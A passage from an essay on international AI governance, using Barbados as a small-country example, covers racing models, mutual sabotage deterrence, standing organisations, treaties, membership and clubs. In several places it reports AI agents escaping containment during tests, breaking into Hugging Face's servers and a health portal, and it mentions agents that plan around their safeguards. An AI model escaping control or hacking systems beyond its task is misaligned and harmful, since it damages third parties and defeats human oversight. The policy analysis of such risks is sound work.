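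### What one country could do alone

A government can regulate its own developers. Under a national law, a company that is careful loses less ground to its domestic competitors, because they have to be careful too. For this to work, the dangerous developers must be in that country and the law must cover what they do before release. Klonick points out that most existing and proposed rules do not apply to models that companies use only internally. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order creating a framework for the government to vet the most advanced systems for up to a month before public release, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026). But the model that led the attack on Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

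A better American law would also protect Barbados, at no cost to it. The main objection is that developers in other countries could keep racing. American and Chinese companies develop almost all the leading models, so strict laws in those two countries could prevent most such accidents today without a new organisation. But each government may hesitate to go first, and Barbados cannot make either of them act.

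A country could instead try to stay far enough ahead that it can be careful without being overtaken. This requires a large lead and a willingness to give up some of it for safety. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader with an enmity of 1 towards its rivals takes full precautions only if its lead is at least 1, which is the whole difference between no safety and complete safety. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of races between states, is more encouraging. In that study, the state that is behind does not use the risky technology unless it catches up, as long as it is not very capable or the rivalry is only moderate.

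A national lead is unreliable protection because companies also race against others in their own country. American developers may be months ahead of Chinese ones but only weeks ahead of each other. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* cites a recent finding that dividing an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed. The Hugging Face incident happened in the leading country, whose lead had not made OpenAI careful enough.

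Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a more forceful option in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that a great power that tried to dominate the world through AI would have to expect its rivals to sabotage the project, through anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It can work only if rivals notice a dangerous project in time, can damage it and can make a believable threat without starting a war.

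The main objection is that governments may misjudge what their rivals are doing, as the United States did with Soviet missiles, and an attack based on such a mistake could lead to war. The threat is also poorly suited to preventing accidents. It might discourage a bid for world domination, but few governments would bomb a data centre because its owner ran careless tests. Even a willing government would have to find out in time, and OpenAI itself took about a week to discover what its agents had done. Sabotage could also cause an accident if it damaged the systems that keep agents under control.

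Barbados cannot regulate OpenAI or credibly threaten to sabotage it, so it would have to contain foreign AI agents at home. Its banks, hospitals and power companies would need to detect an agent and stop it before it did serious harm, without knowing whose it was. Hugging Face did this reasonably well. The same defences work against criminals, so they are worth having anyway.

But the agents reached 41 of Hugging Face's servers even though it is a technology company that could use AI models to investigate the intrusion, and a Barbadian hospital would probably have done worse. The agents had also used accounts on other companies' services, so blocking traffic from OpenAI would not necessarily have kept them out.

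For accidents, Premise 2 is therefore mostly true of countries without frontier developers, at least until their hospitals and power companies can defend themselves as well as Hugging Face did. It is only partly true of the United States, because better laws could prevent many of the accidents that begin there. The United States would still have to rely on its domestic defences against an accident that began in China, as Barbados does, though its defences are much stronger.

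## From a shared risk to a standing organisation

At least one accident with American AI agents has already affected a foreign government. Australia said in 2026 that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The breach supports premise 2, because Australia is a rich country and its defences still failed. But it does not show that Australia needed an international organisation, because better security at OpenAI might have prevented the breach, and an American law could have required that security.

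Even where national defences are inadequate, cooperation may not do better, and it can work without a standing organisation. In 1963, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union used a short memorandum to set up a hotline for nuclear crises, which needed operators in both capitals but no organisation. The argument therefore still depends on premise 3, about common rules, and premise 4, about a standing organisation.

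### When common rules would reduce the risk

Rules for frontier AI would achieve little without the two leading countries, the United States and China. Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, said at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi in February 2026, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (Free Malaysia Today). In November President Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*).

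In practice the United States is more flexible. It signed the Delhi summit's closing statement along with 85 other countries, though it had refused to sign the previous year's. Signing was easy because the statement contained no concrete commitment to regulate AI. In November it also signed an agreement with nine partners, including Japan, India and Britain, to protect the supply chains behind AI. "No nation can secure the foundations of the SI era alone," the State Department said, according to News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). SI is short for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI.

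The American government seems to object more to outsiders regulating its companies than to international cooperation. An organisation that could give orders to OpenAI is therefore not feasible for now, but one that compares test results or circulates warnings may be feasible.

Governments also need to know that the rules would work, which means that they would change what developers do and that the change would make AI systems safer. Rules for containing agents during tests would probably meet both conditions. Competition gives each company a reason to hurry, so without rules some might not contain their agents properly. Only a few companies run the most dangerous tests, and engineers already know how to isolate a computer network.

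Rules are harder to specify for agents that can understand their safeguards and plan around them, because nobody can reliably control such agents. Governments could still agree to delay the tests or pay for research. Rules for developers come too late for open-weight models that people have already downloaded, though common rules for other companies, such as DNA suppliers, might still help. Premise 3 is therefore true of some risks and doubtful for others.

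### What a permanent body adds

In *Why States Act through Formal International Organizations* (1998), the legal scholar Kenneth Abbott and the political scientist Duncan Snidal asked why governments so often work through permanent bodies when they could deal with each other directly. They gave two main reasons. A permanent body centralises work, so one stable staff does it for all the members. It can also be independent, meaning that its staff have some freedom to act on their own and no single state controls them.

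Centralisation saves governments from each repeating the same work. When a company releases a new model, one laboratory could test it and send the results to a hundred governments, most of which could not test it themselves. A permanent body can also settle in advance who calls an emergency meeting, who attends and what an incident report has to contain. The attack on Hugging Face peaked over three days in July, which is too little time for governments to negotiate a procedure.

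Information is more believable when it comes from an independent source. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council sent IAEA inspectors rather than American soldiers to find out what nuclear weapons work Iraq had done. Iraq's sympathisers could have dismissed a purely American report as propaganda.

Abbott and Snidal also describe "laundering", in which a government accepts something from an international body that it would refuse from another state. For example, it may find it less humiliating to accept loan conditions from the International Monetary Fund than from the United States. Similarly, China would be unlikely to let American officials inspect its data centres, but it might admit inspectors who did not answer to Washington. This is a guess, because neither country has offered to admit any inspectors.

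After the cryptographic warnings of December 2026, an independent technical staff with access to the details could have told countries without classified briefings how quickly to act, but the United States would first have had to trust that staff with the secret.

Members can limit an organisation's independence by cutting its budget, withholding information or overruling its staff, and powerful states design organisations to suit themselves. Abbott and Snidal think even powerful states have a reason to leave the staff some freedom, because an organisation that everyone regards as a puppet is no use as a neutral party. Their article explains why states find such bodies useful, but it does not measure how often the bodies succeed.

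Some jobs need neither centralised work nor independence. For example, two governments can warn each other by telephone. A joint testing laboratory needs a permanent staff, but it may not need independence, since its members might let one trusted country run it. Independence matters most when rivals want to know whether the other side is keeping a promise.

### One body or many

Even if AI needs permanent bodies, it may not need one central body. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) drew lessons from the history of trade, climate and other international agreements in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* They define centralisation as the degree to which one global institution oversees an issue. Trade is highly centralised under the World Trade Organization (WTO), whereas hundreds of separate agreements cover the environment.

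They found two advantages in centralising. The first is political power. Countries negotiating environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of breaking WTO rules, so the WTO influences even subjects outside its remit. The second is coordination, because without a central authority, bodies can work against each other. The Montreal Protocol encouraged companies to replace chemicals that destroy the ozone layer with hydrofluorocarbons, which turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. An amendment corrected this only decades later.

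The second advantage is efficiency. Each extra organisation needs its own experts and holds its own meetings, which campaign groups and small countries such as Barbados struggle to attend. AI already has this problem. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* lists work by UNESCO on ethics, by the ITU on useful applications and by UNICEF on children, as well as advisory bodies and resolutions at the UN itself.

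However, central institutions are slow to create. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree to cut tariffs by 26%. In the Uruguay Round of trade talks, which began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree to a 38% cut. The comparison exaggerates the effect of having more parties, because the later talks also covered services and intellectual property. But AI meets two conditions that, according to Cihon and colleagues, each make agreement on a new technology especially hard: a few states have much more at stake than the rest, and companies know much more than governments.

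A central institution can also be brittle. Lobbyists need to win over only one body, and if it fails publicly, governments may lose confidence in later, better proposals. The International Labour Organization found it very hard to reform its own procedures in the 1990s. A body that survives but achieves nothing can also make it harder to create a better one.

Strict rules also tend to discourage countries from joining. Negotiators of the Paris Agreement on climate change kept its legal obligations few so that the American president could join without the Senate's approval. The United States later withdrew anyway, leaving the other countries with the weaker agreement.

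Cihon and colleagues think two other considerations could favour either side. One is forum shopping, where governments with several bodies to choose from take an issue to whichever suits them. Rich countries moved intellectual property from one UN body to another and then to the WTO, despite protests from developing countries. But campaigners and sympathetic governments also used forum shopping to get a ban on landmines, by leaving a stalled UN forum and negotiating a separate treaty.

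States can also coordinate with or without a central organisation. The WTO grew out of a general agreement and many regional and sectoral trade treaties, although this took decades.

The paper concludes that a well-designed central body with a coherent set of issues could be valuable, but that a badly designed one could be worse than fragmentation. It recommends watching the existing bodies first. This is only a limited objection to an AI organisation, since a fragmented system can contain several standing organisations. The paper mainly warns against giving one body responsibility for everything from chatbots to autonomous weapons.

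### A weak pledge now or a strong body later

Slowness matters more when the danger already exists. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each of the five countries in the earlier example has a 2% chance per year of releasing a dangerous model. They could sign a pledge that immediately lowers each country's chance to 1.5%, or create an organisation that lowers it to 0.5%, but only after it starts work.

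| What the five countries do | Chance of at least one release in ten years |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 64% |
| Sign the pledge now | 53% |
| Create an organisation that starts work after five years | 47% |
| Create an organisation that starts work after eight years | 58% |
| Sign the pledge now and have an organisation after five years | 40% |

The organisation alone does better than the pledge only if it starts within about six and a half years. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. An AI organisation that took as long would not reduce the risk in the first ten years.

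The best result comes from having both the pledge and the organisation, and governments can have both if the first leads towards the second. But the pledge could also make the organisation less likely, because ministers who have signed something may feel they have dealt with the problem. The countries would then stay at 53%.

### What governments and companies have set up

Several looser arrangements already exist, and most of them are only months old.

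After their leaders met in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to create a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on risks and benefits, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The agreement set no date for the channel to open. It also left unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other, as InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) pointed out. Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a dialogue in which the two countries would also share testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

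Even a hotline requires preparation. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then need a threshold for notifying each other of incidents, and probably some dedicated technical staff.

Rivalry limits how far this can go. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said Trump and President Xi Jinping had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions, but no written statement included the agreement. In the same week, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Chris McGuire, a former American national security official, thought September's modest results might be close to the most the relationship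 would allow.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November covers more subjects. Developers promised to disclose their models' known risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate the models and have ways of shutting them down. Governments promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including cross-border damage, and to open confidential channels for whistleblowers. The signatories also plan a public collection of test results and will study a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026).

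Reports differ on who signed. A list published by the Canadian government contains the leaders of six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil-society groups, as Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026) reported on 10 November. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* also names Japan. The leaders of Japan and Britain took part in the meeting, which may explain the difference, but neither country is on the list. The Call remains open, so more may sign. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reported that the governments of the United States and China, Google and Meta had not signed.

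The text has no penalties or binding deadlines and names no international authority that could order a company to stop, as Diario Huarpe's *Regulación de la IA* notes. France had not signed the Call for Control in September, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. Seven weeks later, France launched its own call, and Finland and Norway signed both.

On 29 September, the heads of the American companies Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, together with OpenAI's president, signed a separate voluntary accord with President Trump. Under the accord, each company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an independent auditor and make a board committee responsible for getting problems fixed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* adds that companies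 should ensure that their models do not hack other systems in unintended ways.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". According to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), it contains no penalties and leaves open who will choose the auditors and what standards they will apply. Trump told reporters, "They're going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both this accord and the Paris Call, and no Chinese company signed either.

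National AI safety institutes, such as Britain's, have had an international network since November 2024. The United States promoted the network, which is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members carry out joint tests, and the Paris signatories want to build on its work. The network can improve the tests, but it cannot make a developer hand over a model or act on a bad result.

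The UN's arrangements include every member state. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses the evidence, and its report informed the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The next is due in New York in May 2027. The Panel warns that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence about a danger is clear. Annual meetings are poorly suited to that problem.

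Domestic law can also reach foreigners. The EU's AI Act applies to foreign developers that put general-purpose models on the European market, and fines can reach 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover. American chip restrictions affect data centres in other countries. These laws are much stronger than the promises because companies have to obey them. But their power abroad depends on the size of the European market and on American control of chip technology. Barbados has neither a large market nor control of chip technology, and it has no vote on European or American laws.

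| Arrangement | What it binds anyone to do | Whom it covers | What it leaves undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | A political agreement to talk and to warn each other | Two governments | Triggers, contents of a warning, warnings to other countries |
| Paris Call | Voluntary promises on testing, incident reports and shutdown | Six states, ten companies and four civil-society groups on the published list | Deadlines, penalties, authority to order a halt |
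| White House accord | Voluntary controls and audits | Six American companies | Choice of auditors, common standards, penalties |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Nothing; members share methods and test jointly | Governments with testing institutes, but not China | Access to models by right, action on the results |
| UN Panel and Global Dialogue | Nothing; they provide evidence and discussion | All UN members | Rules, testing, checks on compliance |
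| Domestic law with foreign reach | Legal duties, with penalties | Companies that need the regulating country's market or technology | Conduct outside that reach, a say for other countries |

Cihon and colleagues suggested asking whether the bodies in a fragmented system contradict each other, whether they coordinate, and whether they fill gaps without being told to. These arrangements do fairly well on the first two questions. The Paris Call and the White House accord both include independent evaluation, and the Panel's work feeds into the Dialogue.

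These arrangements do worse at filling gaps. If an American AI agent broke into a Barbadian hospital's computer systems, none of them would oblige anyone to tell Barbados. Nor does any of them let a neutral party check American and Chinese developers against the same rule. Filling the first gap would require a duty to report and someone to pass the reports on. Filling the second is the kind of job for which Abbott and Snidal thought independence mattered.

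### What treaties have achieved

Governments might fill these gaps with a treaty, but treaties often fall short of their aims. *International Treaties Have Mostly Failed to Produce Their Intended Effects* (Steven Hoffman and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 224 studies of treaties' effects and used meta-analysis to combine the results of the 82 higher-quality ones statistically.

Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, but treaties on human rights, humanitarian matters, the environment, the sea and security mostly did not. Enforcement mechanisms were the only design feature that showed potential to improve results in these less successful fields. Treaties that worked seemed to do so mainly by changing what governments considered normal, rather than through slower legal processes.

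Trade treaties may succeed because breaking one hurts identifiable exporters abroad, whose governments can retaliate with tariffs. If a country quietly skips an AI safety test, however, it may not hurt anyone for years. On this evidence, governments should not expect much from a promise about AI safety without enforcement.

But the study is indirect evidence about AI. It covers no treaty on advanced AI, and an AI agreement might not count as a security treaty. For example, an agreement to allow only tested models onto national markets would work partly like a trade treaty.

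A treaty's effect is also hard to establish, because countries choose which treaties to join. Some join after already deciding to change their behaviour, which makes the treaty look more effective than it was. Governments may also save treaties for the hardest problems, which makes treaties look less effective than they are. And comparing members with non-members can miss a benefit that both enjoy. If a treaty prevented a pandemic, countries that never signed it would be spared too.

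Finally, Hoffman and colleagues studied treaties rather than organisations. Many treaties have no inspectors and hardly any staff, so their poor record does not show that an organisation would fail. It does suggest that an organisation's staff would need something to enforce, or at least some way to ensure that violations have consequences.

### Objections to having an organisation at all

Some critics fear a concentration of power. Control of an organisation that could halt AI development anywhere would be valuable to any government, and countries could not easily escape the organisation's mistakes. Trump's hostility to "globalist regulation" overlaps with this worry.

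The objection is strongest against a body that would own powerful models or could shut down other people's, and much weaker against one that writes standards and reports on whether countries follow them. The IAEA, for example, inspects nuclear plants but does not control them. Doing without an organisation also leaves power concentrated, since a few companies and two governments now make most of the important decisions about frontier models.

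A second worry is lost innovation. If a rule delayed a better version of India's eye-screening system, for example, some patients could lose their sight. The harm also grows if safety rules become outdated and prevent companies from adopting safer methods.

Careful limits on the organisation's remit would avoid much of this loss. Programs that only read eye scans are not advanced AI, and rules on hacking tests or biological weapons need not affect them. A single international test could also spare developers from repeating similar tests in many countries. Frontier developers would still lose something, and governments should count that loss, along with spending on staff and inspections, when they weigh up cooperation. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have supported slower development, so the people with most to lose commercially do not all think that speed is worth any risk.

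Companies might also capture the organisation, making it serve their interests instead of the public's. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* makes this argument about the White House accord. Leading companies already have the safety teams and board committees the accord describes. If Congress later turned it into law, they would comply at once, while small competitors and open-weight developers would have to pay for new staff and audits. US Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson has likewise described the big laboratories' safety campaign as a way to keep competitors out.

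The accord is imperfect evidence for this. AI Central itself says that the companies had publicly demanded binding federal oversight and then signed something weaker. A voluntary accord does not burden their rivals, so the strategy depends on a later law that may never pass. Capture is still a serious danger, because the companies know more about their models than any regulator does. But they can influence national rules too, and they wrote much of their own rulebook in Washington without any international organisation.

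Large states can do the same. Cihon and colleagues point out that the United States has led most successful forum shopping. Having many bodies doesn't protect small countries from forum shopping, because only large countries can afford to send experts to every meeting. One organisation might therefore give Barbados more influence than six informal groups, but only if its rules gave small members a real say.

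The last objection is that an organisation could make people feel safe without making them safer. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the contents of the Paris Call but that it would never work without regulators. The French safety group CeSIA said it had no means of enforcement (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute called the Delhi statement "another round of generic voluntary promises". The computer scientist Stuart Russell, however, thought the Delhi commitments were "not completely inconsequential" and wanted governments to build on them with binding ones.

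False reassurance could make a country worse off even if the organisation made some developers safer. In the earlier example, a country whose defences stop 90% of the harm has an expected loss of $0.96 billion a year. Suppose an organisation made one of the five developers completely safe, and the country then relaxed its defences so that they stopped only 85% of the harm. Its expected loss would rise to about $1.2 billion a year.

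This is a good reason for the organisation to publish what it has failed to check as well as what it has checked. It is also a reason to keep paying for patches and vaccines. Informal pledges carry the same danger, arguably more of it, because nobody has the job of checking whether the signatories kept them.

Addressing one of these objections will often make another stronger, unless the organisation has strong powers over a narrow subject. A body strong enough to avoid false reassurance is more likely to alarm people who fear concentrated power or lost innovation, but weakening it until it alarms nobody may mean it achieves very little.

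### When premise 4 holds

A standing organisation is better than looser arrangements for a particular job if several conditions are true:

- The job never finishes. Governments can agree on the format of an incident report once, but someone has to receive and compare the reports every week.
- The job needs a shared staff or a neutral party. If two governments can do it by telephone, they should.
- No existing body could do it as well with a new mandate and more money.
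- The states that matter for the job will provide information, access and funding. An organisation that collects incident reports without any from American companies would miss most of the important incidents.
- It can start soon enough to help, and countries keep their pledges and national defences going in the meantime.
- It reduces expected harm by more than it costs, including slower innovation and any false reassurance.

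Collecting incident reports and warning the countries affected comes closest to meeting these conditions. The work is continuous, small countries cannot do it alone, and it would not require anyone to give orders to American companies. The network of AI safety institutes might take on this work, but it would then need a permanent secretariat and would start to become an international organisation. The main doubt is whether the United States and China would share reports beyond their own channel.

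An independent body is most needed to check whether American and Chinese developers obey common limits, because neither side would believe the other. For now such a body would have little to check, because the two governments have not agreed on limits for frontier models and the American government says it does not want international ones. If they did agree, each would want proof that the other was complying, and premise 4 would become much easier to defend.

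## Membership: which countries have to take part

Membership raises two separate questions: which countries have to take part for the risk to fall, and which have to take part for everyone else to accept the rules as legitimate. For example, an agreement between the United States and China could make Barbados much safer without Barbados signing it, but Barbadians might still object that two foreign governments had decided how much danger they should live with.

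### Control over the risk and a say in the rules

To reduce a risk, an organisation needs the countries with authority over that risk's causes to take part, and those countries differ from one risk to another. For rules on how companies contain AI agents during tests, they are the few countries where companies test frontier models. For rules on DNA orders, they are all the countries that have a supplier, including some with no AI industry.

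A country has a claim to be heard if the risk could hurt its people, and for the worst risks that means every country. "Every nation needs a seat at the table," Guterres said in Shanghai in July 2026 (Xinhua, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026). In Bridgetown he said that countries exposed to the technology should have a voice in decisions about it (EconoTimes, *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence*, 2026). Many governments seem to want that voice. At the UN General Assembly's main week of speeches in 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues.

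Legitimacy has practical value when a rule has to work inside many countries. A government that had no part in writing a rule on synthetic DNA orders may enforce it half-heartedly, and terrorists could exploit that. But rules for AI tests in California would work just as well without Barbados's consent. Barbados still deserves a hearing on those rules, though it could get one as an observer, or through a right to see incident reports, without full membership.

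Weakest-link risks favour broad membership. If suppliers with 80% of the world's DNA-making capacity screen their orders, a terrorist can still try one of the others, so getting the last few countries to join matters as much as getting the first few. A small group is better for reaching agreement quickly and setting demanding rules. In 1947 a small group of countries agreed on tariff cuts within months, while the much larger Uruguay Round took more than seven years. Rules that every government will accept also tend to be weaker than those the keenest governments want.

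Political scientists describe this as a trade-off between breadth and depth. Breadth is how many countries join, and depth is how far the rules make them go beyond what they would have done anyway.

### Who controls the computing power

Computing power gives a rough idea of which countries matter most for rules on AI developers. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%, according to the UN Panel's figures, which The National reported in July 2026. All other countries together have 10%.

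Suppose the danger from AI developers is proportional to computing power, and common rules remove three-quarters of it wherever they apply. Both assumptions are invented. In the last column of the table, half the danger instead comes from copies of models that people have already downloaded, which rules for developers cannot affect.

| Who takes part | Computing power covered | Danger removed if all of it comes from developers | Danger removed if half comes from copied models |
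|---|---|---|---|
| Every country | 100% | 75% | 38% |
| The United States and China only | 90% | 68% | 34% |
| Every country except China | 85% | 64% | 32% |
| Every country except the United States | 25% | 19% | 9% |
| Every country except the United States and China | 10% | 8% | 4% |

On these assumptions, two countries can remove nine times as much danger as all the others combined. If the aim were only to make developers more careful, nearly 200 governments would not need to take part.

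Computing power is a much worse guide to which countries have to take part once people can copy a model, because a criminal can run a copy in a country with no supercomputers. The measures that still help, such as software updates and DNA screening, have to work in as many countries as possible. The United States and China could prevent some of this danger by agreeing on which models their companies may publish, but they would have to do so before the files are online.

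A country's share of computing power also doesn't show how good its models are. The United States has five times as much computing power as China, yet in March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7%, according to Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026). The two countries had traded the lead several times since early 2025. Leaving China out could reduce coverage by much more than the table's drop from 100% to 85%, because if Chinese developers are close behind, American ones may refuse to slow down without them.

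Finally, the figures are based on where the computers are, but other governments may also have some influence over them. An American company's data centre in the Gulf counts towards the host country, although the United States can pressure the company and restrict its supply of chips.

### The Call for Control

The 22 leaders who launched the Call for Control in September 2026 came from 20 countries and the European Commission, since Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The Office of the President of Finland lists eleven European countries and Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The Hindustan Times noted that the United States, China, Britain and France were missing.

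By 20 November the total had risen to 32 states and the European Commission, according to the UN envoy Amandeep Singh Gill, quoted by Global Issues. Gill did not name the signatories, but the United States and China were probably not among them, because either signature would have been major news and President Trump was still rejecting "globalist regulation" that month. Without those two countries, the signatories have at most 10% of the computing power in the table, and probably much less.

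This would be a fatal weakness in a regulator, but the Call only asks governments to explore an institution. The signatories have begun the necessary preparation. Leaders from 31 countries took part in an online follow-up meeting, and experts from interested states will then discuss possible international mechanisms, according to Cotidianul's *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu*. Some signatories also have influence that the computing figures don't measure. The European Union, for example, can set conditions for selling models to its hundreds of millions of consumers.

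The Paris Call offers another way to include American computing power, because companies can sign it. The first published list had six states and ten companies. By 23 November it had grown, and President Emmanuel Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, according to RTTNews' *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. The signatures of OpenAI and Anthropic cover more frontier development than those of most governments. However, a company can withdraw its promise more easily than a state can leave a treaty, and it cannot bind its competitors.

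### Why agreements stay small or shallow

Gill's total may keep rising, but countries often sign a weak text and then refuse a demanding one. The economist Scott Barrett explained why in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). An agreement between governments lasts only if no member would do better by leaving, and it grows only if outsiders would do better by joining.

Suppose, in the earlier example of five countries, that each member of an agreement pays $0.3 billion a year to reduce its chance of a release from 2% to 0.5%, that outsiders stay at 2%, and that every country's defences stop 90% of the harm.

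| Members | Chance of at least one release | Yearly gain for each member, after costs | Yearly gain for each outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.8% | −$0.02 billion | $0.28 billion |
| 3 | 5.4% | $0.12 billion | $0.42 billion |
| 4 | 3.9% | $0.27 billion | $0.57 billion |
| 5 | 2.5% | $0.41 billion | No outsiders |

An agreement between two countries would lose them money, so they would not form one. With three members, each gains, and none wants to leave, because the other two would give up and the benefit would disappear. A fourth country would gain $0.27 billion by joining, but it already gains $0.42 billion by staying out. The agreement therefore stops at three members, even though all five countries would prefer full membership to none.

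Negotiators could get all five countries to join by asking for less, but this would reduce the risk less than strict rules among three countries. Suppose the rules only required each country to cut its chance of a release from 2% to 1.5%, at a cost of $0.04 billion. All five would accept, since each would save slightly more than that even if it acted alone. But the overall chance of a release would fall only to 7.3%, and the countries would have made the change without any agreement.

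Barrett similarly found that self-enforcing environmental treaties attract many countries mainly when cooperation adds little to what those countries would do separately.

This is less discouraging for AI than for the climate, because the United States and China have most of the computing power, so a coalition of those two could be enough. But they are also rivals, which the example leaves out, and each may care less about its own gain than about whether the other gains more. Even a strict agreement would achieve little if it left out an especially careless country.

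### Starting small and making others want to join

Barbara Koremenos, Charles Lipson and Duncan Snidal argue in *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (2001) that states choose an institution's features, including its membership, to suit the problem they face. They expect states to restrict membership when members are tempted to cheat, so that free-riders cannot enjoy the benefits, and when governments are unsure of each other's intentions, because a demanding entry requirement shows which states are serious about cooperating. They expect broader membership when governments mainly disagree about who should gain most, since more members can make more kinds of deal.

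States face all of these problems at once with AI. Competition tempts developers to cut corners, governments distrust each other, and poorer countries want access to computing power in return for their support. The theory therefore suggests a small group for strict limits on testing and a large one for bargaining over access, rather than a single membership for AI as a whole.

Restricting membership also works less well for safety than for trade. A trade club can deny outsiders its low tariffs, but a safety club can't stop a careless outsider from benefiting when members prevent a computer worm, and its members remain exposed to any worm the outsider releases. A safety club therefore needs some other benefit that it can withhold from outsiders.

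In *Climate Clubs* (2015), William Nordhaus proposed a club of countries that would reduce their emissions and charge a uniform tariff on imports from non-members. In his simulations of 15 regions, only very limited cooperation survived without penalties, but fairly small tariffs produced a large, stable club with deep emissions cuts.

In the five-country example, a penalty of about $0.16 billion a year on each outsider would make the fourth and fifth countries join. That is roughly half the cost of the safety measures, because joining already gives each country part of the benefit. According to RTTNews, Macron has suggested something similar for AI, arguing that market access should depend on accepting the Paris Call's principles.

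A club can pressure outsiders to join only if it has something they need. The United States could withhold chips, which would make staying out painful for almost any country. Barbados has no such leverage. The European Union has some leverage because its market is large, but it depends on American models and chips.

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argue in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998) that cooperation usually goes deeper if the keenest states start alone and admit others later, once those others are willing to accept more. Suppose five countries want safety rules with a strictness of 9, 8, 4, 3 and 2 out of 10. If all five set up the organisation together and each has to agree, the strictness will be 2. If the two keenest countries start alone, they can agree on 8 and require newcomers to accept it. The European Union grew somewhat like this, from six founding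 members to 27.

The difficulty for AI is that the states keenest to join a safety club have few of the dangerous models. Members of a young trade bloc benefit from each other's markets immediately, but a safety club does little good until the United States and China join. Europe also had decades to add members. If the club's founders write detailed rules before the frontier states join, those states may insist on rewriting them or may stay away.

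The United States does join clubs when it leads them and gets something concrete in return. In 2025 it launched Pax Silica to build secure supply chains for AI, chips and critical raw materials. Fourteen countries had joined by the time Norway did, according to the Norwegian Government's *Norway Joins the Pax Silica Initiative*. Finland is also a member, so both countries behind the Call for Control belong to an American-led club. But Pax Silica does not cover model safety, and its members joined partly to protect their own access to technology. A safety club that offered similar access might be easier to expand than one that only imposed obligations.

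### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

States outside a club can also found their own. In July 2025 China proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) with headquarters in Shanghai. In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) compared the plan with 14 other AI laws, declarations and institutions. They read each one's public documents and recorded who could join, what it emphasised and how much of its institutional structure existed.

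They measured emphasis by adding the scores for sovereignty, development and openness and subtracting those for rights and safety. A positive number therefore means more attention to sovereignty and development. Their machinery score gives one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. For laws, it reflects the bodies that enforce them. These are some of the results:

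| Institution or instrument | Who can take part | Breadth, from 0 to 1 | Emphasis | Machinery, from 0 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | Any state | 1.00 | +2.0 | 1 |
| BRICS statement on AI (a group of large emerging economies) | A club | 0.40 | +2.0 | 1 |
| UN Panel and Global Dialogue | Any state | 1.00 | 0.0 | 3 |
| Global Partnership on AI | States with shared values | 0.50 | −1.0 | 4 |
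| Network of AI safety institutes | States with shared values | 0.25 | −1.0 | 3 |
| EU AI Act | A region | 0.33 | −2.0 | 5 |

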